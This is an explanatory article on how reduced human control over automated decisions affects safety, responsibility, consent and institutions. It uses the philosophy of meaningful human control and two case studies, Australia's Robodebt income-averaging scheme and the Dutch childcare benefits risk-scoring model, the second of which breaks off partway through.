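# Reduced human control over automated decisions: effects on safety, responsibility, consent and institutions

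## What human control over a decision requires

An automated decision is a decision about a person, or an action in the world, whose content comes from software, whether or not a human signs it. Welfare agencies use automated decisions to grant or refuse payments, lenders use them to score borrowers, and armed forces use them to propose targets. In many of these settings, a person formally remains in charge. Human oversight means that people check, correct or stop an automated system, and legislators increasingly rely on it to keep such systems safe and fair. Whether it does depends on what the person in charge can actually know and do.

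Suppose a woman applies for housing benefit after her partner has moved out. The agency's software reads incomes from tax records and household members from the address register, which still lists the partner. It adds his wages to hers, finds the total above the limit and marks the claim for refusal. The caseworker who opens the file sees the total and the recommendation, but not whose wages were counted. He can reject the recommendation, but that sends the claim back to the software, which reads the same register and produces the same total. He has sixty more files to close before evening, and the refusal goes out under his name.

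Officially, a caseworker decided this claim. He appeared to have an override, the power to replace a system's result with a different one. In practice, he rubber-stamped the result, which means he formally approved it without independent judgement. This did not require any laziness or ill will on his part.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for the human's position come from the military. As Wood (2026) explains in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, a human in the loop takes a direct part in each decision, while a human on the loop lets the system run but can override it at any time. When the human is out of the loop (Wood writes "off"), nobody can guide or override the system once it is running. The caseworker is in the loop. If the software sent refusals by itself while a supervisor watched the totals and could halt the run, the supervisor would be on the loop. If the letters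 went out overnight and nobody could stop them, the agency's staff would be out of the loop.

These terms describe a person's place in the decision process but don't specify how much control that person has. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that someone can be in the loop and still lack the information or options to influence the outcome. They cite an operator whose whole task is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on".

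Conversely, Wood argues that people can control a system with no human in the loop by fixing in advance where, when and on what it may act. Wood is writing about weapons and assumes that their users want to obey the law, but the idea also applies to other automated decisions. An agency could let its software approve, but never refuse, claims from single adults with verified payslips, and have it send all other claims to staff. No human would look at the approvals, but the agency would still have more control over its results than the one that employs the caseworker.

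### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They conclude that a person needs four things to do this reliably: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone who only observes lacks it, as does someone who has only what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or an action that the workplace ignores by default. The caseworker's reject button is a pseudo-option. If he could correct the household record by hand, but doing so took forty minutes and irritated his manager, the option would be unattractive but his causal power would be real, and the problem would be something else.

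Epistemic access means knowing enough to act well in a situation, including what the system is doing, what might go wrong and what each intervention would lead to. The caseworker does not need to read the code. It would probably be enough for his screen to list the household as two adults next to the claimant's statement that she lives alone. He lacks this information because of the screen layout, though discussions of opaque AI can suggest that missing information is always a deep technical problem.

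Self-control, in this account, is the ability to choose any of the available courses of action and carry it through. Exhaustion and tedium undermine it. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job in which so little happens that a normal person's mind will wander. A caseworker on his sixtieth file is in a similar position. A shortage of time leaves too little room to take in the information and, when the chance to override lasts only an instant, also removes the power to act. Reliable software adds automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

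The remaining condition concerns what the person wants. A racist who oversees university admissions may have all the power, knowledge and self-control that oversight requires, and use them to disadvantage applicants of colour. Conflicts of role are a more ordinary problem. If the agency rates the caseworker by files closed per day, every correction counts against him. Sterz and colleagues observe that accountability rules can backfire too, because staff who must file a report after each override may let a bad result stand when they doubt that they could justify changing it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 study of oversight jobs, applies the four conditions to the design of the work itself. It says that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions, but that motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

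On this account, a person is morally responsible for an outcome if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Effective oversight is therefore moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. By withholding power and information from the caseworker, the agency has also removed the grounds for blaming him. It may blame him anyway, which would put him in a moral crumple zone, where an operator takes the blame for a failure that he had little power to prevent. People in such positions seem to be aware that they lack power and information. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had one.

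Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because a factory robot and an admissions tool require different things. Their four conditions are more useful for identifying what a given job lacks than for certifying that it lacks nothing. A person who meets all four is in a position to catch errors but may still miss some.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gave the classic argument that sometimes nobody is responsible for a decision like this refusal, even though it seems that someone else must be if the caseworker is not.

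The argument begins with the principle of justice that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and choosing freely among alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies in the operating manual what it will do, and an operator who uses it accordingly takes over control and responsibility. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. A machine that keeps learning while in use disrupts this arrangement, because its rules of behaviour change in response to surroundings that nobody can fully foresee. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict what it will do.

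Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, seriously damaging a business deal. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the operator gave no wrong command. Better engineering would not remove the problem, because a system that learns by trial and error must make errors. Human supervision would not always help either. Matthias discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, and the program would be unnecessary if a pathologist were there to check it. Society can therefore give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, a growing class of harms for which no person meets the usual conditions of responsibility.

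The housing software, however, applies a fixed rule to stale data and does not learn. A competent programmer could find the fault in an afternoon. Matthias's argument gives no reason to expect a responsibility gap here. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that gaps also occur in cases like this, because a bureaucracy can spread a decision over so many people that each has a fair excuse. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also think there are four kinds of responsibility, any of which can be absent.

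Matthias was concerned with culpability, or deserved blame. In the housing case, the register office recorded what residents reported, the contractor built what the agency ordered, and the caseworker followed procedure. When everyone can escape blame, people have less reason to prevent the next error, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. People who are angry but have no proper target may also blame a scapegoat.

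Moral accountability is the milder, everyday duty to answer when somebody asks "why did you do that?" A doctor who passes on a diagnosis from an opaque system may be unable to fulfil it. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses a similar case devised by Kevin Baum and colleagues. Herbert, a personnel executive, rejects a job applicant on the advice of an accredited system, unaware that it is biased against Black women. Kozlovski describes him as "a messenger delivering the system's verdict", because he can explain why he took the advice but not why the system advised against hiring her.

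Officials owe a stricter duty of public accountability. They must justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliament, that can question them, pass judgement and impose consequences. Digital agencies create a gap in this accountability because much of the judgement once exercised by caseworkers who met citizens now belongs to the programmers who turn statutes into code and the analysts who choose the data. Many of them work for private contractors, and few courts or parliaments examine what they do. Someone in the housing agency decided that the address register, rather than the applicant's own statement, would settle who lives in a household. That policy choice affected every separated couple among the claimants, yet it may be recorded only in a technical specification. Claimants therefore lose contestability, the practical ability to learn the grounds of a decision, challenge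 it and have it changed.

Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm before it happens. A gap arises when people do not recognise the duty as theirs, or recognise it but lack the skill, standing or courage to act on it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a technology manager who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that she has no duty to minimise their ill effects on people's privacy or well-being. This gap can exist before anyone has done anything blameworthy.

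### Is there really a gap?

Some philosophers think the alarm over gaps in blame is misplaced. In a 2016 argument that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI with bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Society accepts that no one is culpable in such cases, provided that engineers kept the risk as low as technology allows and did not impose it unfairly on particular people. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are tolerable. But they object that bridges have settled standards of reasonable care, while the standards for AI are still disputed, and requiring risk to be "as low as technologically feasible" leaves engineers to settle them.

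A more direct reply is that there is no gap, because somebody chose to use the machine. A commander who sends out a weapon knowing that it is unpredictable cannot later use its unpredictability as an excuse, and neither can a car company's manager who knowingly puts an unpredictable vehicle on the road. On this view, designers, deployers and managers remain answerable however independently the system runs. Matthias partly concedes the point in a footnote, which allows that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly warning of the dangers.

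This argument about blame is convincing where the people who made earlier decisions about the system knew the risk or should have known it. It does much less for the woman whose claim the agency refused. Someone must be able to find out why the software counted two incomes before anyone can explain it to her, and the agency's director can be answerable in principle for buying the software without anyone having that ability.

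The philosopher John Danaher, by contrast, argues in *Tragic choices and the virtue of techno-responsibility gaps* (2022) that some gaps are welcome. He has in mind choices in which every option wrongs or fails someone, as when two patients need the same organ. Whoever makes such a choice carries guilt and attracts blame, however well they choose. Handing it to a machine can spare people that burden, and the loss of responsibility is then part of the benefit. Even if one accepts this for transplant lists, it applies to few administrative decisions. The housing claim involves no tragic choice, because the woman lives alone, her income is below the limit, and the agency simply made a mistake.

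### Meaningful human control: tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread through the debate on autonomous weapons after the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in 2013. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to define it precisely. They borrow from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. The first requirement excludes drug-induced acts, and the second excludes acts produced by brainwashing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the process to include machines and the organisations around them, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

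Tracking requires that the system respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans, and to the relevant facts. A system meets this condition only if its behaviour would have changed to match different reasons or facts. An image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies does not meet it. The classifier sorted its pictures well, but it did so by detecting the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The housing software has the same defect, because its output is right for couples who live together but does not change when one of them leaves. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) calls the response to facts world-tracking, and separates it from reason-tracking, the response to people's values, purposes and changing instructions.

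A system does not have to be sophisticated to satisfy the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists. If the car drives in a separate lane that keeps them out, it may still be under meaningful human control, because the road's builders have removed the situations in which it would go wrong.

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. Suppose a commander knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and that she can be held to account for using it, but orders an unlawful attack with it anyway. This satisfies tracing. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view it also satisfies tracking, because the weapon's behavior reflects her reasons, even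 though they are bad. Meaningful human control therefore ensures that someone is responsible for the conduct, but doesn't guarantee that the conduct is decent.

In their example of failure, a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will allow for them. The commanders accept responsibility for the weapon but overestimate it because they lack training. Someone in the chain understands the limits and someone accepts responsibility, but no one person does both. The same problem can easily arise in a housing agency. The contractor knows that the register is updated late but assumes that caseworkers check it, while the caseworkers know that they must answer for refusals but assume that the register is current.

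The account is hard to apply because its definition does not settle whose reasons count. A claimant, a finance ministry and the legislature that passed the benefit law want different things from the same software, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may therefore disagree about whether a system is tracking the relevant reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later proposed ranking reasons by how closely they bear on the system's behaviour. In their example, a driver, Lucy, takes the wheel from her automated car because she feels like driving. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes control back, because her momentary wish may not override the more distant aim of safety.

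Kozlovski objects that such a ranking needs a common scale, and that for many choices none exists. When two patients have equally serious but different claims to an organ, the reasons permit either choice without requiring one, so a system has no single right output to track. Tracing also becomes harder. A doctor who learns that the system favoured one patient for her age knows why that choice was acceptable, but still cannot tell the other patient's family why he was not chosen. As one remedy, Kozlovski considers having software detect such cases and pass them to a human. The objection hardly applies to the plain entitlements that make up much of welfare law, but it does apply wherever an official may make an exception for hardship.

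Wood argues against the tracking condition with the example of a smart thermostat that learns to keep its owner comfortable. One day it cools the office because the owner is wearing a thick sweater, but a colleague whom cold makes ill is visiting. The thermostat has failed to respond to a moral reason that its owner had. Wood argues that it is still plainly under the owner's control, and that the owner is at fault for forgetting. The example counts against a strict reading of tracking, on which every overlooked reason is a loss of control. It counts less against a reading that requires only enough responsiveness for the purpose. That reading is closer to what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote, though they do not say how much is enough.

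That missing threshold also troubles people who write rules. A critic in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls "meaningful" overly vague and contentious, and Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, report that the concept has no universally accepted definition and is hard to use directly in legislation. In an early attempt at measurement, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines behavioural data from drivers of partly automated cars with questionnaires about how much control they felt they had. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using software tools, add a complication. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a system can track a person's immediate reasons perfectly while failing to track the more distant ones.

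### Consent and institutional stability

Reduced control can also damage the consent of the people affected, which neither the four conditions nor tracking and tracing directly describe. Consent is valid when it is informed, specific, freely given and revocable. The housing claimant probably ticked a box that let the agency combine her records. If nobody told her that the address register would outweigh her own statement, her consent was not informed. Agency staff who do not know how the software reaches its totals would also struggle to inform her. If one tick covered every use of her data, her consent was not specific. She needed the rent money and had no other way to apply, so her consent was scarcely free, and she could have withdrawn it only by withdrawing her claim.

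The other is institutional stability, an institution's capacity to keep working and to be accepted as legitimate, even after it has made errors. Every benefits agency makes errors, and a stable one finds and corrects them before they multiply. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, count this among the main uses of public accountability, because officials who have to explain their failures learn from them. A caseworker who could see the second income and strike it out would give the agency its first sign that the register was out of date. Without that sign, the agency goes on refusing separated claimants and may learn of the fault only when enough of them have taken it to court.

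## Robodebt: welfare debts raised without a human check

The Australian government had many signs that its benefits software was producing false results, but it stopped only after recipients sued. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink program, used a mostly automated process known as Robodebt to demand money back from current and former recipients. According to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation, the federal government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people.

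### How averaging created false debts

Australian law ties income support to what a person actually earns each fortnight, so that someone without work gets help when they need it. Recipients therefore reported their earnings to Centrelink by the fortnight. The tax office instead held the total that an employer had paid a worker over a period, and the employer could state that period as loosely as "this financial year".

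*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces an overview of how the department used these records, written by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023. The department's software compared the two sets of figures, and the department told recipients to go online and explain any discrepancy. If a person did not answer, gave details that failed to explain the difference, or agreed with the tax figure, the software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights of the reported period. If the averaged income was too high for the benefit the person had received, the department raised a debt.

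Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the financial year, or A$26,000 over 13 fortnights, and claims no benefit while she is working. In the other 13 fortnights she has no job, correctly reports no income and receives the full benefit. Her employer reports only that total for the year. Averaging divides it by 26 and assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

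Suppose, using invented rates for simplicity, that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. An averaged income of A$1,000 a fortnight would cut the benefit by A$450, so she would appear to have been entitled to only A$50. Over 13 fortnights, the false overpayment comes to A$5,850, and a ten per cent penalty brings it to A$6,435. Averaging also understates her income in the fortnights when she was working, but she claimed no benefit then, so this error does not reduce the debt.

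The employer's total and her declarations were both true, and appeared to conflict only because the total covered a year and each declaration covered a fortnight. Averaging gives the right answer when a person earned the same amount every fortnight and the employer gave exact dates. Many people who move on and off benefits have irregular earnings, so the department used the method on the group for whom it was least reliable.

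### The checks that the department removed

Matching tax records to benefit records predated Robodebt. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes the earlier procedure, in which matching turned up roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year and staff investigated the 20,000 or so with the highest risk. A compliance officer contacted the recipient if necessary and could require payslips. If these did not settle the matter, the officer used legal powers to obtain fortnightly payroll records from the employer and entered them into a debt calculator. Departmental guidelines allowed averaging only when nobody could supply fortnightly figures. An officer could add the ten per cent penalty only if satisfied that the person had withheld information, or had knowingly or recklessly failed to declare income, without a reasonable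 excuse.

Robodebt kept the data matching but dropped most of the other steps in the earlier process. The department stopped writing to employers. It treated the tax figure as sufficient grounds for a debt unless the recipient disproved it, and the system automatically applied the penalty to people who did not reply. The department also planned about 783,000 reviews for 2016–17 instead of the usual 20,000, because it reasoned that any discrepancy from earlier years might indicate a debt. The Royal Commission pointed out that officers had already examined the worst cases from those years and had probably found most of the money.

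The burden of proof now lay with recipients. They had to document earnings from as long as five years before, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. The staff who designed the letters left out the compliance team's telephone number to make people respond online. Many former recipients had moved and never saw a letter. When they did not reply, the department averaged their income. It had reason to expect that many people would not reply, because only about 40 per cent had made contact during the 2015 pilots.

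Replying to the letter could be just as costly. It asked people to confirm an employer's name and a total, and many did because the total was right. Nobody warned them that the department would spread the total over the whole period and use the result to charge them a debt. They had confirmed a fact about their earnings without giving informed consent to how the department used it.

The recipient had in effect become the only human check on the calculation. Glenn observed that the project moved complex fact-finding and data entry from the department to the individual. Unlike the caseworker with sixty files to close, a recipient had a strong motive to find the mistake. But she lacked epistemic access, because the debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the sum. According to the department's own figures, by 27 January 2017, 76 per cent of the people in the online system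 had debts based on averaging, 99,404 people in all.

### A simple calculation on a large scale

Robodebt used no machine learning. It averaged income by simple division, then used the result in a benefit calculation that anyone could repeat in a spreadsheet. It also had ordinary faults, sometimes deleting income that people had already declared or counting earnings twice because an employer's name was recorded in two different ways. Correcting those faults would have left the main error in place, because the averaging worked as its designers intended.

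From July 2015, while the online system was still in development, staff applied the same rule by hand to about 100,000 discrepancies. Automation made it practical to apply the rule to nearly everyone. By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as the cases its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

During the manual phase, everyone who responded had also spoken to an officer who could listen to an explanation and exercise judgement. Glenn thought that the project's managers had failed to see how much this mattered. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission as saying that the automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did".

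The scheme was opaque to recipients only because the department did not explain it. A paragraph about averaging in the first letter would have let many of them spot the error. Requirements to make algorithms more interpretable, which dominate discussion of opaque AI, would not have helped.

### The harm

The department recovered debts by cutting current benefits, taking tax refunds and hiring debt collectors. It collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people. Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, lost A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). Katherine Prygodicz, who later led the class action, twice faced demands for more than A$14,000, as Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*.

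The harm was more than financial. *‘Shameful chapter’* (The New Daily, 2021) reports that when Justice Bernard Murphy approved a first settlement that year, he spoke of financial hardship, of shame at false accusations of cheating and of recipients who had taken their own lives. Kath Madgwick told SBS that her son Jarred died by suicide within hours of learning that he supposedly owed A$2,000. Beach accepted that many deaths connected with the debts had been documented.

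Robodebt also failed to save the government money. The government had expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt itself. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) puts the eventual cost at about A$565 million, excluding further compensation the government later agreed to pay.

### Warnings that did not stop the scheme

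Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with legislation based on actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed a ministerial briefing which stated that the plan would need a change in the law. By early March the proposal prepared for Cabinet said no legislation was necessary. Cabinet approved the proposal, which did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change.

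People could challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed individual government decisions. To do so, they needed some idea of what had gone wrong, and the department's paperwork gave them little. Those who appealed sometimes won, and several tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal these rulings. It recalculated the debt in each case but kept averaging everyone else's income, so the appeals helped a few individuals without giving anyone control over the scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this first level, which made them easier to ignore.

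The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had a better chance of stopping Robodebt. Complaints about Centrelink had nearly doubled between July 2016 and January 2017, and the Ombudsman's office asked whether income averaging was legal. The Department of Social Services supplied a new legal opinion that averaging was acceptable as a last resort, but the opinion cited no statute or case. When the office pressed for earlier advice, senior officials handed over the 2014 opinion with a false explanation of why it no longer applied.

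In April 2017 Glenn criticised the letters, the website and the planning, but called the debts "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS", the Department of Human Services. They were accurate only in the sense that the software calculated correctly from an annual total. Glenn also rejected public claims of a 20 per cent error rate, because about a fifth of the people who made contact had owed nothing under the manual process too. That comparison leaves out people who never made contact, who were the most exposed to averaging. His account of the old and new procedures remains useful, but ministers cited his conclusion for the next two years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

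Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, used recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism, which the Royal Commission called an abuse of power. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz told the Department of Social Services in a draft opinion that the law did not permit income averaging from tax data. The department never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

In 2019, two recipients' Federal Court cases finally forced the government to address whether averaging was lawful. In the first case, Masterton, the government's lawyers advised in March that averaging had no statutory basis. Human Services used other evidence to recalculate the debt as zero, hoping to end the case, instead of asking the court for a ruling. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached the same conclusion about averaging. The second case, Amato, then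 ended in a settlement, with the court declaring that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. On 19 November, shortly before that settlement became formal, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone. It later promised to refund or cancel every debt that relied on averaging.

An external tribunal, an ombudsman and several sets of lawyers served as checks on Robodebt, and most of them noticed the fault or came close to noticing it. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* quotes a preface in which Commissioner Catherine Holmes called the failure of these checks disheartening and wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of legal foundation.

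### Who answered for it

Recipients started a class action on the day of the November 2019 announcement. The first settlement, which Murphy approved in June 2021, paid them about A$112 million in addition to refunds. The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These supported a more serious allegation, misfeasance in public office, which means that officials knew or did not care that they were acting unlawfully and that people would probably suffer.

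The government settled again, and on 23 June 2026 Beach approved a further A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for costs. Most people who had repaid a false debt can take a fixed A$1,750, and those who had not can receive A$1,000 if they show some loss. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment, and the last of these payments should arrive by July 2028. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a death to which a debt had contributed. Because the parties settled, no court ruled on whether the five senior officials had committed misfeasance. But Beach said that the case was stronger for the period from 2017, and that the government would have had little hope of escaping liability for what its officials did.

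Holding individuals to account took longer. In July 2023 the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In June 2024 the Anti-Corruption Commission declined to investigate, saying it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, as The New Daily's *Anti-corruption watchdog won’t pursue robodebt referrals* (2024) reported. It then opened an investigation in April 2025.

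The results came out in March 2026. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The investigators cleared the other four of corruption. They did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because key admissions from the inquiry could not be used in a criminal trial.

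Morrison was among the four cleared of corruption. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, investigators blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to spot the misleading advice. The Royal Commission had been harsher, finding that he knew the plan still relied on averaging, had read weeks earlier that averaging needed new legislation, and took the proposal to Cabinet without asking why that warning had disappeared. The two findings are compatible, because a minister can fail in his duty to inquire without being corrupt.

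Matthias's responsibility gap does not apply to Robodebt, because the scheme's designers could have predicted each debt to the dollar. Senior officials had the authority to stop the scheme, legal advice that gave them reason to, and more than four years to do it. By the standard of Sterz and colleagues, these officials met the conditions for moral responsibility but lacked fitting intentions.

The problem of many hands seems to fit better. One department ran the scheme, another held the legal advice, a minister took the proposal to Cabinet and an ombudsman appeared to approve the result. Each could blame somebody else, but not every excuse was fair, because some of these people had deceived the others. Withnell's and Wilson's conduct helped create the confusion that later made blame hard to assign.

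Some smaller decisions come closer to a real responsibility gap. The Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone had thought about the legal grounds for adding the penalty or for demanding information from recipients. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would call this a failure of active responsibility. But both departments employed lawyers and senior managers whose job was to ask such questions, so neglect is a more accurate word for it.

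The people responsible for Robodebt could therefore be identified, but institutions were slow to hold them to account. The Royal Commission judged that it was apparent by the beginning of 2017 that the scheme was probably illegal, and the corruption findings came nine years later. The public paid the compensation. No Australian government fell over the scheme, whereas a Dutch government fell over its enforcement of childcare benefits. De Somerville called the absence of criminal charges "grossly disappointing", and it makes little difference to someone in her position whether blame was impossible to assign or had few consequences.

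### The missing law on automated decisions

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made two recommendations specifically about automation. First, it recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated government services. Under this framework, people affected would have a clear path to review, departments would explain in plain language on their websites how the process works, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. Second, it recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their fairness and technical workings.

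The Commission also recommended changes to address failures outside the software, including attaching legal advice to Cabinet proposals and publishing first-level social security rulings that raise important legal points. These changes might have done more to stop Robodebt than a rule about automation, because averaging was already unlawful. Publishing the business rules would also have helped, since any welfare lawyer could have compared "divide by the number of fortnights" with the statute.

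In November 2023 the government accepted both recommendations on automation, at least in principle, but this committed it to little because each asked it only to "consider" acting. A public consultation on a framework ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026, Rowland, Wells and colleagues' *AI Consumer safety priorities* still listed the framework as something ministers planned to develop. The Ombudsman found that the government had not followed the two recommendations when it automated aged care assessments.

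Some narrower rules exist. *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, states that a system that itself makes an administrative decision under legislation needs express legislative authority. The note is guidance for officials preparing new laws and gives no new right to a person with a doubtful debt.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 to put the two recommendations into law. It has not passed. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would have to assess risks before automating, tell people when an automated decision affects them, explain the decision, and ensure that humans can override high-risk systems. The bill would also create a public register of systems and give the Ombudsman the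 power to audit. It covers automated administrative action rather than AI alone. A law limited to AI might not have covered Robodebt.

The duty to explain would have addressed the scheme's most obvious defect. An override would have helped only if officers had been looking at the cases, and the department had set out to eliminate that work. Terry Carney, a former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging helped prompt the 2018 legal opinion, doubts that such measures go far enough. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that recent and proposed reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural reasons governments adopt harmful systems. For Robodebt, those reasons included a savings target that depended on keeping staff out of the process.

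## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: reviewers given a score without reasons

In the Netherlands, an official examined every benefit application that the tax authority's software flagged, the kind of check that Robodebt had removed. The tax authority still wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded that they repay their childcare benefit, often over a small mistake. The scandal became public in 2018, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

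Childcare benefit began in 2005 and covers part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) puts the share at up to 96 per cent for low-income households and a third for high-income ones. The tax authority pays in advance and calculates the final amount afterwards, so parents may have to repay some of it. The poorest families receive the most, so they have the most to repay if the authority decides they weren't entitled to it.

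### What the model scored

From April 2013 to November 2019, the tax authority used a risk classification model to choose which new or changed applications for childcare and rent benefit its staff should check by hand. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, describes the process. Once a month, before payments went out, the model gave every draft decision a score from 0 to 1 for the risk that it contained an error. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of applications scored below 0.2. Staff received as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time to check. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, reported in July 2020 that staff in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8, then the next highest.

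The score combined several dozen indicators. For childcare benefit they included income, existing benefit debts, the number of children, whether the parent had a partner, and the distance between home and childcare. The model derived its thresholds from the data. If errors were more common among parents who lived over ten kilometres from the childcare centre, for instance, a longer distance raised the score. Parents who paid only a small share of the childcare costs themselves tended to score higher, because staff had found more mistakes in such parents' applications. But the benefit covers nearly all the costs of the poorest parents, so paying a small share is also a sign of a low income.

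Another indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, counting dual nationals as Dutch. Not having Dutch nationality raised the score, though never enough on its own to get an application selected. According to the ministry, staff included this indicator partly because of a fraud case involving Bulgarians and partly because, in their experience, applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes. A second letter, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), disclosed another indicator linked to nationality. It measured the age of a person's citizen service number to establish how long they had been in the country.

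Staff first trained the model on applications that colleagues had already judged correct or incorrect. They then kept adding the outcomes of cases that the model had selected, along with some that they had picked at random. Each round of training changed the model's weights, which could weaken a bad indicator. The nationality indicator, for example, lost its predictive value as the training data came to include more correct applications from people without Dutch nationality. Staff then removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019.

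Training could also entrench reviewers' mistakes, because the model learned what counted as an error only from their decisions. The ministry admitted that staff wrongly cut benefits when parents did not send documents or when the authority failed to record them properly. If such a case was labelled an incorrect application in the training data, the model would give higher scores to similar parents. How often this happened is unknown.

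### What the reviewers could not correct

The officials did not know why the model had selected the applications they handled. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, they did not see the score either. They knew only that each file had been sent to them for checking.

The officials had power over the payment. The model never decided whether someone was entitled to benefit, and the officials neither reduced nor stopped the benefit in 30 to 40 per cent of the selected applications. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, they had causal power but lacked epistemic access, because they could not see why an application had been selected.

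Suppose an application scores 0.85, mainly because the mother has no partner, is not Dutch and lives twelve kilometres from the childcare centre. An official who knew this could phone her, learn that the centre is next to her workplace, and close the file. He could also tell the data specialists that the distance indicator was flagging commuters. Without the reasons, he has to check everything and can't tell her what she needs to clear up. Any gap he finds in her papers may have nothing to do with why the model selected her.

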